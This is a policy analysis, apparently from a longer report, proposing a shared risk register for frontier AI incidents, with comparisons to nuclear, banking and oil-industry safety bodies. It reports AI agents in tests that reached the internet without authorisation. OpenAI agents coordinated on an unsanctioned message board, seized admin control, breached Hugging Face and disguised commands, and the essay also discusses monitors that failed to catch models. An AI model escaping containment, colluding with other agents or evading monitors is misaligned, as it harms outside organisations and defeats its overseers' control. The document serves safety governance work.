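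Only the British count comes with its own exposure figure, 122 runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in ten of them, or 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, there were 19 such actions, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% rate applies to agents under those conditions, not to the products that customers use.

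### What is scarce

Raw events are plentiful, but developers have no common way to count them. The British tests produced 10 incidents or 19, depending on whether one counts runs or actions. The visa applications could be one incident or 20, and the wiki episode could be one or about 17,000. If one developer counted episodes and another counted posts, their totals could not be meaningfully compared.

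NIST has begun to work on this. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and their recommendations included common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October definitions are a good start, but firms also need a rule for when several actions count as one incident.

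Exposure figures are even harder to find. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. Suppose that two developers have identical models with that rate, and that each model also misbehaves once in every 20,000 ordinary runs:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
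| Incidents in ordinary runs | 50 | 50 |
| Adversarial test runs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Incidents in adversarial tests | 150 | 600 |
| Total incidents | 200 | 650 |

Developer B looks more than three times as dangerous because it tested four times as much. If a regulator published only the totals, developers could look safer by testing less. They should report runs and incidents separately for ordinary use and adversarial tests, and preferably for each major model.

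Independent investigation is scarce partly because no agency is responsible for it. Australia's air accident investigator is separate from the aviation regulator, and was able to criticise how the regulator planned its inspections. In the United States, the nearest equivalent for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major threats until the administration cut it in January 2025, as Mother Jones notes. According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

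Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. That is better than an internal review, but a company that commissions an investigation can usually influence its scope. GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A compulsory investigation could also establish which controls were still intact at the end, information a convenor needs to weight a precursor.

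Someone with access across firms could see whether several companies have the same weakness. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Any other developer with a similar arrangement would want to check its own machines the same day. It would need to know how the machines came to be connected, but it wouldn't need to see Anthropic's model or the victims' names.

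## A worked register entry for frontier AI

A sector register for frontier AI could take its first rows from risk lists that developers and regulators already use. These lists agree on most of the main risks, but they mostly describe what a model might be able to do, whereas a register row must describe an event. The illustrative entry below, which doesn't come from any existing register, covers the event "an AI agent under test or training acts on outside systems without authorisation".

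### Where the lists agree

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' safety frameworks, identifies three areas of growing agreement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers models that act against human intentions and models that automate AI research. The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

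Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, monitors models in four domains, covering 15 developers that include DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The table compares the three lists with the twelve published frameworks, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarised them in December 2025.

| Risk | Forum's survey | EU code | Concordia's monitor | Frameworks, out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
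| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two domains | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11, counting one that lists only malware |
| Loss of control or autonomous behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | 2 |

Three more frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, cover automated AI research, which the Forum counts as autonomous behaviour. Even so, developers' frameworks cover loss of control less often than weapons or cyberattacks, although loss of control has the most incidents in 2026.

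Concordia uses benchmarks to score each model's capability and safety, and combines the scores into a Risk Index. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index so far had risen over the past year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. But the highest index so far can't fall, so these figures don't show that the typical model became riskier. Concordia also treats honesty as a proxy for loss of control, but measuring honesty is very different from testing whether an agent stays inside its sandbox (the sealed environment where it is supposed to work).

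The report rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low risk in all four domains. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models later caused most of the incidents described below. Those models were newer and ran without their usual safeguards, and one was an internal prototype. Monitoring released models is therefore useful for comparing products, but it would miss much of the risk this entry covers.

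When a model crosses a framework's capability threshold, the developer decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. According to the Forum, developers mostly estimate these risks qualitatively, and any numbers often come from experts.

Several developers consider only how much risk their model adds to what other tools already make possible. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If 12 successive models each raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 80%, even though no single release would look alarming. A sector register could track this cumulative increase.

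To turn the lists into rows, a convenor has to say what happens and to whom. "Cyberattacks" might become "criminals use a model to shut down several hospitals". For loss of control, developers already have real events to work from.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI traces the Hugging Face breach back to May. An agent in training had a task that required the internet, which OpenAI had blocked, so it tried to get out through an internal store of software packages. Within days, other agents were using the store as an unsanctioned message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet and used exposed login tokens to set up projects on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach.

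OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs. Around 26 May, one team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders rebuilt the store, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

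Agents were back on the internet the next day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 live server workers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The Forum wrote in 2025 that extreme risks typically lack adequate warning signs. This breach was not a catastrophe, but it came more than six weeks after OpenAI's staff first noticed agents bypassing the controls. A register that recorded precursors would have had at least three entries by the time of the breach.

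*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents may have attacked a company to evade a check that didn't exist. A register should record the motive as a judgement until investigators agree.

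OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In all three, the testing contractor Irregular ran an environment that was supposed to be offline but had internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

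In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further tests, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. A register therefore needs a date next to each entry in its cause column.

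Meta's case became public in early August. CTV News reports that Meta blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that gave a model internet access during an evaluation. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. TechRadar also lists Google among the companies that disclosed unauthorised actions, and a convenor would ask Google for the same details.

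### An illustrative entry

The entry below combines these cases. "Documented" means a company or an investigator has published the information, though often nobody independent has confirmed it. "Judged" means someone has interpreted the evidence or made a choice, and "unknown" means the accounts above are not enough to determine the answer.

| Field | Entry | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | An AI agent under test or training acts on outside systems without authorisation | Documented |
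| Causes: environment | Internet left open by mistake; internal services that agents could misuse | Documented |
| Causes: behaviour | Tasks with no permitted solution; rewards for forbidden shortcuts; models that explain away signs that a target is real | Judged |
| Controls | Network isolation, which failed; monitoring, which missed incidents or led to no effective response; product safeguards, switched off for the tests | Documented |
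| Risk owner | The developer of the model | Judged |
| Exposure | Runs in which an agent could reach outside systems against the tester's intention | Unknown |
| Likelihood | At least seven incidents at three developers by early August 2026 | Documented, as a minimum |
| Consequence so far | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records and unauthorised code at several organisations | Documented |
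| Worst credible consequence | Lasting damage to a service that many people depend on | Judged; probability unknown |
| Treatment: developers | Two independent layers of network isolation; wider monitoring; faster shutdown | Documented as planned or under way |
| Treatment: sector | Independent checks of contractors' test environments | Judged |
| Indicators | Time from the first unauthorised action to the shutdown; unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs of a standard test | Judged |
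| Review date | 31 January 2027, then quarterly, and after any serious incident or major model release | Judged |

The developer owns this risk because it chooses the test, supplies the model and decides which safeguards to turn off. Anthropic took a similar view when it said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A contractor should still own any treatment that depends on its machines.

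**Exposure.** Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six runs among the 141,006 in its first search is about 1 in 23,500. Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, which makes Anthropic look almost 3,000 times safer. But the larger set counts transcripts instead of runs, and it includes many tests in which an agent had no realistic way to reach an outside system. The useful denominator is the number of runs with an unintended internet connection, which neither total gives. If there were only 100 such runs, seven incidents would mean a rate of 7%.

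If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, then between 0.8% and 3.5% of them joined the attack. But their decisions weren't independent, because one agent started the main message board and others recruited each other through it. A convenor should count this as one incident and also record the 700 participants. Running twice as many agents could more than double the harm, because each new agent may find others already available to help.

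**Likelihood.** The seven incidents are OpenAI's activity on Hugging Face in May, the July breach, four Anthropic incidents and one Meta incident. Incidents this frequent fall in the top likelihood category on most grids. The true number may well be higher, since Anthropic's first search missed one of its four. It could also be lower if cases with the same underlying fault were counted as one incident.

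Newer models may be less likely to behave this way. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do to a real target.

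**Consequence.** The documented harm is moderate but the possible harm is severe, so the entry records what has happened separately from the worst credible outcome. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face breach "a major warning shot". Anthropic considers its incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. Both views can be right, since a familiar fault can do more damage in a more capable model. The entry has no overall rating because, without a precursor weight, nobody can convert the seven incidents into an expected number of catastrophes.

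### Which controls to restore

The companies ran these tests without their usual product safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

A developer can switch off some of these safeguards and keep others. For example, it can turn off a filter that refuses hacking requests, so that the test works, and keep a separate control that blocks contact with anything outside the test.

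Clearer instructions might also help, with little effort. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the company thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if they had. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its product's standard instructions and software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Instructions also can't replace closing the connection, because some agents continued after recognizing that they were out of bounds.

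Both companies are expanding their monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so a fairer test would use incidents its designers hadn't seen.

Anthropic's experience gives reason to doubt OpenAI's treatment. Anthropic's new monitor of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. A register shared by the two companies would list Anthropic's result next to OpenAI's treatment, and OpenAI could then test its monitor for the same weakness.

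METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors use. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so a register should treat the reliability of these records as needing further testing.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Like the legal reporting deadlines, these limits are measured from detection, whereas the indicator in this entry is measured from the agent's first unauthorised action. In the July breach, OpenAI began stopping the runs 11 days after the agents returned to the internet. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

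The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them itself, but only because it searched after OpenAI's disclosure. It has since moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Moving engineers shows effort, but measuring the time to shutdown would show whether it worked.

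### Causes that no single register would show

Five of the seven incidents, Anthropic's four and Meta's one, happened in tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Each company could list a misconfigured test environment in its own register. Only a comparison of the registers would show that much of the problem might be at Irregular, and that one set of checks there could protect several developers.

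Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described its incidents involving Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. Including OpenAI, three of the twelve developers had incidents in tests with Irregular.

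The evidence supports a shared dependency but doesn't prove that a single fault caused every case. Irregular might have made one mistake in a common template or several in different environments. Anthropic also described a misunderstanding between itself and the contractor, so the customer may be partly responsible. Irregular emphasised that these were not sandbox escapes and said it had no open issues.

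Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute in the British case had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Closing a contractor's accidental connections would therefore not have prevented that case. A register that sorted cases only by contractor would miss the behaviour they have in common.

A shared register would have made little difference if it had started only when Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, because Meta's case was public by early August. It could have helped much more if someone had noticed and shared the January incident at the time. Better still, the convenor could have asked each developer which testers it used and arranged an independent check before any incident.

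Tasks that an agent can't complete by permitted means are another possible common cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents probably worked longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work made participation more likely, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of a task being impossible.

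Anthropic's cases follow a similar pattern. Two of its models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their intended target, and the one in the January incident broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a test with no permitted solution.

As a treatment, developers could easily try removing impossible tasks, or letting agents report that a task is impossible and giving them credit for stopping when it is. A convenor could compare unauthorised actions with and without the reporting option, preferably at more than one developer. OpenAI's evaluation came from outside researchers, so other companies that use it could also check for the same impossible tasks.

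### The row and three safety frameworks

The table maps the row onto the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It uses the versions in *Common Elements*, so the comparison would have to be redone for any changes in 2026.

| Developer | Severe risks covered | Nearest match to the row | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity | Covers dangerous capability, but has no separate category for unauthorised action |
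| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Cyber operations | The same |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Cybersecurity | No category for autonomous behaviour |

All three frameworks cover a model's ability to hack, which matters because a model that can't hack is less dangerous if it escapes. But a developer can learn that a model hacks well without learning how often it attacks someone it shouldn't. Of the four companies TechRadar counts, only Google had a framework with a misalignment category.

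The timing of safeguards is another gap. At OpenAI's "High" capability level, a model needs security controls during development but full safeguards against severe harm only before release. Only the "Critical" level requires those safeguards during development. The model that drove the Hugging Face breach was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule tied to release would not have applied to it.

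OpenAI is adding rules for misalignment to its incident response plan, including which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. These rules would fill much of the gap, although they are in a different document from the framework. For the register, where the rules are written matters less than whether someone checks that staff follow them.

Anthropic has also gone beyond its framework with its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which aims to ensure that models do not autonomously cause harm. This aim fits the row closely but needs a measure, such as the rate of unauthorised actions in a standard test. In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new estimate covered the period to 15 July, eight days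 before Anthropic began the search that uncovered its incidents. A shared register with a rule for early review would have required a new assessment straight away.

*Common Elements* lists nine features that frameworks share, including protection of model weights and safeguards for released products, but it has no separate item for keeping an agent contained during a test. Seven frameworks call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, which can mean removing safeguards and allowing more time. OpenAI did both, and its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Tests that measure capabilities more accurately can therefore increase the risk in this row, so a framework that requires them should also set containment rules for them.

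## Whether the design suits a small group of AI developers

A sector risk profile needs firms that do similar work and trust the body running it. It also needs protection for what they disclose, a safety management system in each firm to act on the results, and risks that change more slowly than the profile is updated. Frontier AI developers are similar enough, but there is no body they all trust to run a profile. They also have little legal protection and only parts of a safety management system, and their models change within months. Nuclear operators, banks and offshore oil companies have faced some of the same problems.

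### Similar firms, but only a dozen

The twelve companies with published safety frameworks train large models, test them for dangerous capabilities and let agents operate software. Several have used the same contractor for tests. The companies differ most in how much control they keep after release. A company that runs its own model can cut off an agent that misbehaves, but a company that has published its model's weights can't, because anyone may have a copy. Both kinds of company could share a row in the register for agents that escape during tests, but they would need separate rows for misuse after release.

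Having few firms makes the workshop easier to run. Most of Australia's small-aeroplane operators had no representative at theirs, but an AI convenor could invite someone from every company, preferably an engineer who runs the tests, and agree each risk treatment with the firm that has to carry it out. The drawbacks of a small group are weak statistics and a loss of anonymity, because everyone at the workshop could guess whose incident they were discussing.

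### What made the nuclear institute work

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has belonged to it from the start. INPO's own *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) puts its membership at 27, so INPO shows that a safety body can work with only a couple of dozen firms.

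Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect each plant against standards that often go beyond the law. An inspection takes five or six weeks, and each of the 66 sites has one every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The plant receives a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO checks whether the plant fixes the problems. In 2006 the industry lent more than 600 people for short assignments like these, and they knew the work they were inspecting and took ideas back to their own utilities.

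INPO shares its findings about a plant only with the plant's owner. Members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO documents into lawsuits. When deregulation made some utilities competitors, they continued to share operating experience but not cost or marketing data.

If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise the problem with the member's chief executive, then with its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. The threat was credible because a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, also let the insurer read INPO's evaluation reports, so a bad report could affect a plant's coverage.

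INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own inspectors. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the commission relied on INPO's evaluation reports in place of its own inspections, although it had access to them. The commission sometimes did not issue a warning notice because INPO had already alerted the industry.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation doses and workplace accident rates were a seventh of their earlier level. These figures come from INPO itself. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

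Peer review didn't prevent the cavity in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a member's plant. But INPO published recommendations based on the case in 2002, every US nuclear station carried them out, and INPO's teams checked each one. A register for AI could reasonably aim to spread lessons this way, even if it missed the first accident of a new kind.

The table sets out how much of this AI developers have.

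| What INPO relied on | AI developers' position |
| --- | --- |
| An accident at one plant threatens every operator | Partly true: a breach brings political pressure on all of them, but customers who leave one developer can go to another |
| Inspectors on loan from other members | Hard to copy, because the inspectors would see a rival's unreleased models |
| Confidential reports | Some confidential sharing among the Forum's six members, but no common inspections |
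| An insurer that reads the reports | No equivalent that could make it hard for a developer to operate |
| A regulator with its own inspectors | Reporting duties in some places, but no inspectorate on the nuclear scale |

Outside evaluators could replace the borrowed engineers. In September 2026 Anthropic promised third-party evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If one team of evaluators worked at several companies, it could notice shared faults without any company seeing a rival's models.

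Twelve AI developers could easily afford a budget like INPO's, which was $81.6 million in 2007. Split equally, that would be $6.8 million each.

### An oil industry that hesitated to copy it

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a US presidential commission held up INPO as an example for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal thought much of the model didn't apply. Oil companies were more numerous than nuclear utilities and used more varied equipment, which they moved from place to place. They also worried about exposing proprietary information, and collective action raised more antitrust concerns for them than for regulated utilities. The magazine still found a self-policing body intriguing if the industry adapted the model.

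AI developers are as concentrated as nuclear operators, but they guard their technology at least as closely as oil companies do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill answered the secrecy objection with the chapter title *Safety is not proprietary*. It also wanted stronger government oversight alongside the industry's own reforms.

The oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. INPO does no public or legislative work to promote nuclear power, because that would damage its credibility. An AI convenor would be wise to avoid lobbying too, since a regulator is less likely to trust a risk rating from a body that argues against regulation.

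### Doubts about the comparisons

Some scholars think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for such lessons to carry over. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the analogy and collected the objections to it. The objections include that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Critics also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will advance.

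Many of these objections concern weapons treaties more than plant safety. A government verifying a treaty has to find hidden AI projects, but a convenor works with companies that have already come forward. The breadth of AI's uses is a bigger problem for a register. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this breadth blurs the boundaries between kinds of harm, which makes standard categories hard to set. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and a register would have to assign that event to a category.

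The same objection applies to the comparison with aviation. A birdstrike is much the same event wherever it happens, but an AI agent's "unauthorised action" could be sending an email or stealing a company's code.

Hatz replies that an analogy between two differing cases can still supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss and help identify policies that won't work. That is a good reason to study INPO, but it doesn't show that a copy of INPO would succeed. A sensible register would start with events that have fairly clear boundaries, such as an agent reaching an outside system during a test, and leave diffuse social harms to other methods.

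### How banks pool their losses

Banks that compete with each other share data on their losses through ORX, an association they founded in 2002. The data cover losses from causes such as fraud, system faults and legal claims. Members report every loss of €20,000 or more in standard categories, and ORX returns the pooled data without the banks' names. A bank that has never had a large fraud can see how much large frauds have cost other banks.

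Other banks' losses need scaling before a bank can use them. Suppose a bank with $40 billion in revenue loses $10 million, and an analyst wants the equivalent for a bank with $10 billion. One method multiplies the loss by the ratio of the two banks' revenues, raised to a power *a*:

scaled loss = $10 million × (10/40)^*a*

If losses rise in proportion to a bank's size, *a* is 1 and the answer is $2.5 million. If *a* is 0.25, because a large bank's typical fraud is only slightly larger than a small bank's, the answer is $7.1 million. The analyst has to estimate *a* from many losses at banks of different sizes.

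AI developers could fairly easily scale incident counts to the number of agent runs of the same type. A fault that appears once in 100,000 runs should cause ten incidents in a million. Scaling the damage would be harder. An agent with access to a hospital's records can do more harm than one confined to a spreadsheet, however large the developer is, so the pool would need to record what each agent could access.

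Bank regulators helped ORX. Under the Basel II capital rules, a bank that used its own model to set capital for operational losses had to include external data, which gave it a commercial reason to join a pool. ORX also grew to about a hundred members, enough to keep most of them anonymous. AI developers have neither advantage, though a government could create a similar incentive by asking for sector data in safety assessments.

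### Anonymity in a small group

Removing a company's name from an incident report does little to hide it when there are only twelve AI developers. If a report mentions a contractor used by a quarter of the firms and a type of model that half of them make, and the two details are unrelated, only one or two developers will fit. The same proportions would leave about 22 candidates among 180 aircraft operators. Adding a date or an unusual target would probably identify the developer.

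Totals can also reveal more than intended. If three companies have 50 incidents between them and one had 30, that company knows its two rivals had 20 combined. If a fourth company joins and the next total is 90, everyone will suspect that the newcomer had about 40.

Norway's offshore survey has had this problem even with more events. Vinnem reports that the only precursors it has broken down by company are gas leaks that didn't ignite. Although the companies are identified by codes, industry insiders could perhaps recognize one if its result was extreme.

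It would be better to plan on the assumption that members will identify each other, and to limit what each audience receives and may do with it. INPO knows exactly which plant has a problem, tells the others what went wrong in general, and keeps the plant's evaluation private. An AI convenor could work with three versions of each case:

| Audience | What it receives |
| --- | --- |
| Convenor | The company, the model, the full sequence of events and the evidence |
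| Other developers | The failed control, the fix, and any contractor or software they may share |
| Public | The type of event, whether anyone outside was harmed, and yearly totals |

When an incident involves a contractor, other developers that use it should learn its name immediately, even if this reveals which company had the incident. Withholding the name would protect that company's reputation but leave the others exposed to the same risk.

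### Protection from courts and regulators

INPO's members can promise to keep its reports out of lawsuits, but a confidentiality agreement doesn't bind outsiders, such as a plaintiff who wants the reports. The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position, and it asks for clearer legal protections.

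Governments have only begun to consider these protections. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory safety duties and rapid incident notification for frontier AI companies, enforced by a new regulator. The announcement didn't address limits on how the government could use the reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A separate review, prompted by OpenAI agents' breach of an Australian government health website, recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and the government accepted its recommendations.

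INPO's practice suggests a limit on the protection given to shared information. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure that someone reports it. An AI convenor could follow the same rule. Developers would keep any existing duty to report a serious incident after sharing it with the convenor, but would take on no new duty by sharing a near miss.

### Rivalry and the dominant firm

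A developer that improves a shared control pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Mengesha sees this as the main reason companies underinvest in preparing for failures. Suppose each of twelve companies can spend $10 million on a better control that prevents $36 million in expected losses, spread equally across the twelve. A company that acts alone pays $10 million and gains $3 million. If all twelve act, each pays $10 million and gains $36 million, but any one of them would do better by letting the other eleven pay.

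A register doesn't change these costs, but it can show who has done what and which jobs are cheaper to do together, such as one inspection of a contractor's machines on behalf of every customer. Showing who has done what may not be enough to sustain cooperation, though. Mengesha cites experiments in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing once they no longer knew where the threshold for disaster lay, and AI developers disagree about where that threshold lies for AI.

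One firm can also grow so large that pressure from others no longer affects it much. Vinnem reports hypotheses by the researcher Rolf Bye about the Norwegian energy company Equinor. A company that neglects safety normally risks fines, damage to its reputation and loss of access to licences. Bye suggests that Equinor takes those consequences less seriously as it moves towards a monopoly, while a smaller company that did the same would risk much more. He also thinks Equinor has used its bargaining power over suppliers, which then cut back on maintenance, skills and staffing.

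Nobody has tested these hypotheses, and the end of Norway's safety gains has other possible explanations. The regulator could compare Equinor's results with those of other operators before and after Equinor's share grew. Outsiders can't, because they don't know which code stands for which operator. A convenor for AI could make such comparisons possible by letting independent researchers see named data under a confidentiality agreement.

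No single AI developer has Equinor's position, but developers' bargaining power over their suppliers may already matter. A small testing firm that depends on two or three developers for its income may find it hard to refuse a rushed test or to report a developer's mistake. The register should therefore include the evaluators' own account of each incident.

### What competition law allows

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and exchanging information can count as part of such an agreement. A rival could learn little about prices or products from a description of how an agent escaped from a test, but a lot from the next model's release date or cost per run. INPO's ban on cost and marketing data is a reasonable starting point for the register's rules.

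An agreement among developers to delay their models until a control was ready would carry more antitrust risk than an exchange of incident reports, because it would hold products back from customers. Having safety as its purpose might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A convenor can reduce the risk by publishing a control as advice and leaving each company to decide when to release its model. If a common delay is needed, a government should impose it.

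Older US antitrust guidance for health care set cautious conditions for sharing data between firms. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each figure, and no firm could account for more than a quarter of it. The antitrust agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, but AI developers would have struggled to meet it anyway. They need to hear about an open internet connection in less than three months, and one company can easily account for more than a quarter of the incidents in a single row of the register.

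The Frontier Model Forum says it built its exchange to comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how. Developers that want to go further could ask antitrust authorities for an opinion on a specific agreement that lists what they will and won't share.

### Misuse and secrets

Criminals might read a public risk register, which is not a concern with hazards such as bird strikes. If developers publish that a filter fails against a certain kind of request, they make an attack more likely.

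Vinnem would leave such risks out of Norway's survey, but AI developers can't, since misuse is among the main risks in their frameworks. They could publish the event and the type of control, and keep the method of attack in a restricted version until the affected companies have fixed the weakness. Restricting too much, however, would prevent outside researchers from finding errors in the hidden rows.

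Misuse also makes the list of causes harder to complete. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A convenor should also retest controls against misuse more often than those against accidents, because attackers look for ways round a new filter, whereas a fence reduces kangaroo strikes for years.

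### Developers in several countries

An Australian aviation profile covers firms that answer to one regulator, whereas AI developers answer to several and their governments compete. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

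AI developers and governments are still far from full agreement on safety commitments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

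Developers can still start by sharing simple lessons. Hatz describes Ding's research on US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that complex safety technology is harder to share because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A register entry such as "Check that your test machines are offline" exposes almost no sensitive information, so a convenor could swap entries like it with Chinese developers long before anyone agreed to exchange test results.

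### A system to receive the results

A profile has little effect at a firm where nobody has to act on it. AI developers have safety frameworks, security teams and incident plans, but these don't form a single system that covers every risk and checks whether the controls work. Ziosi and colleagues say that emerging practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

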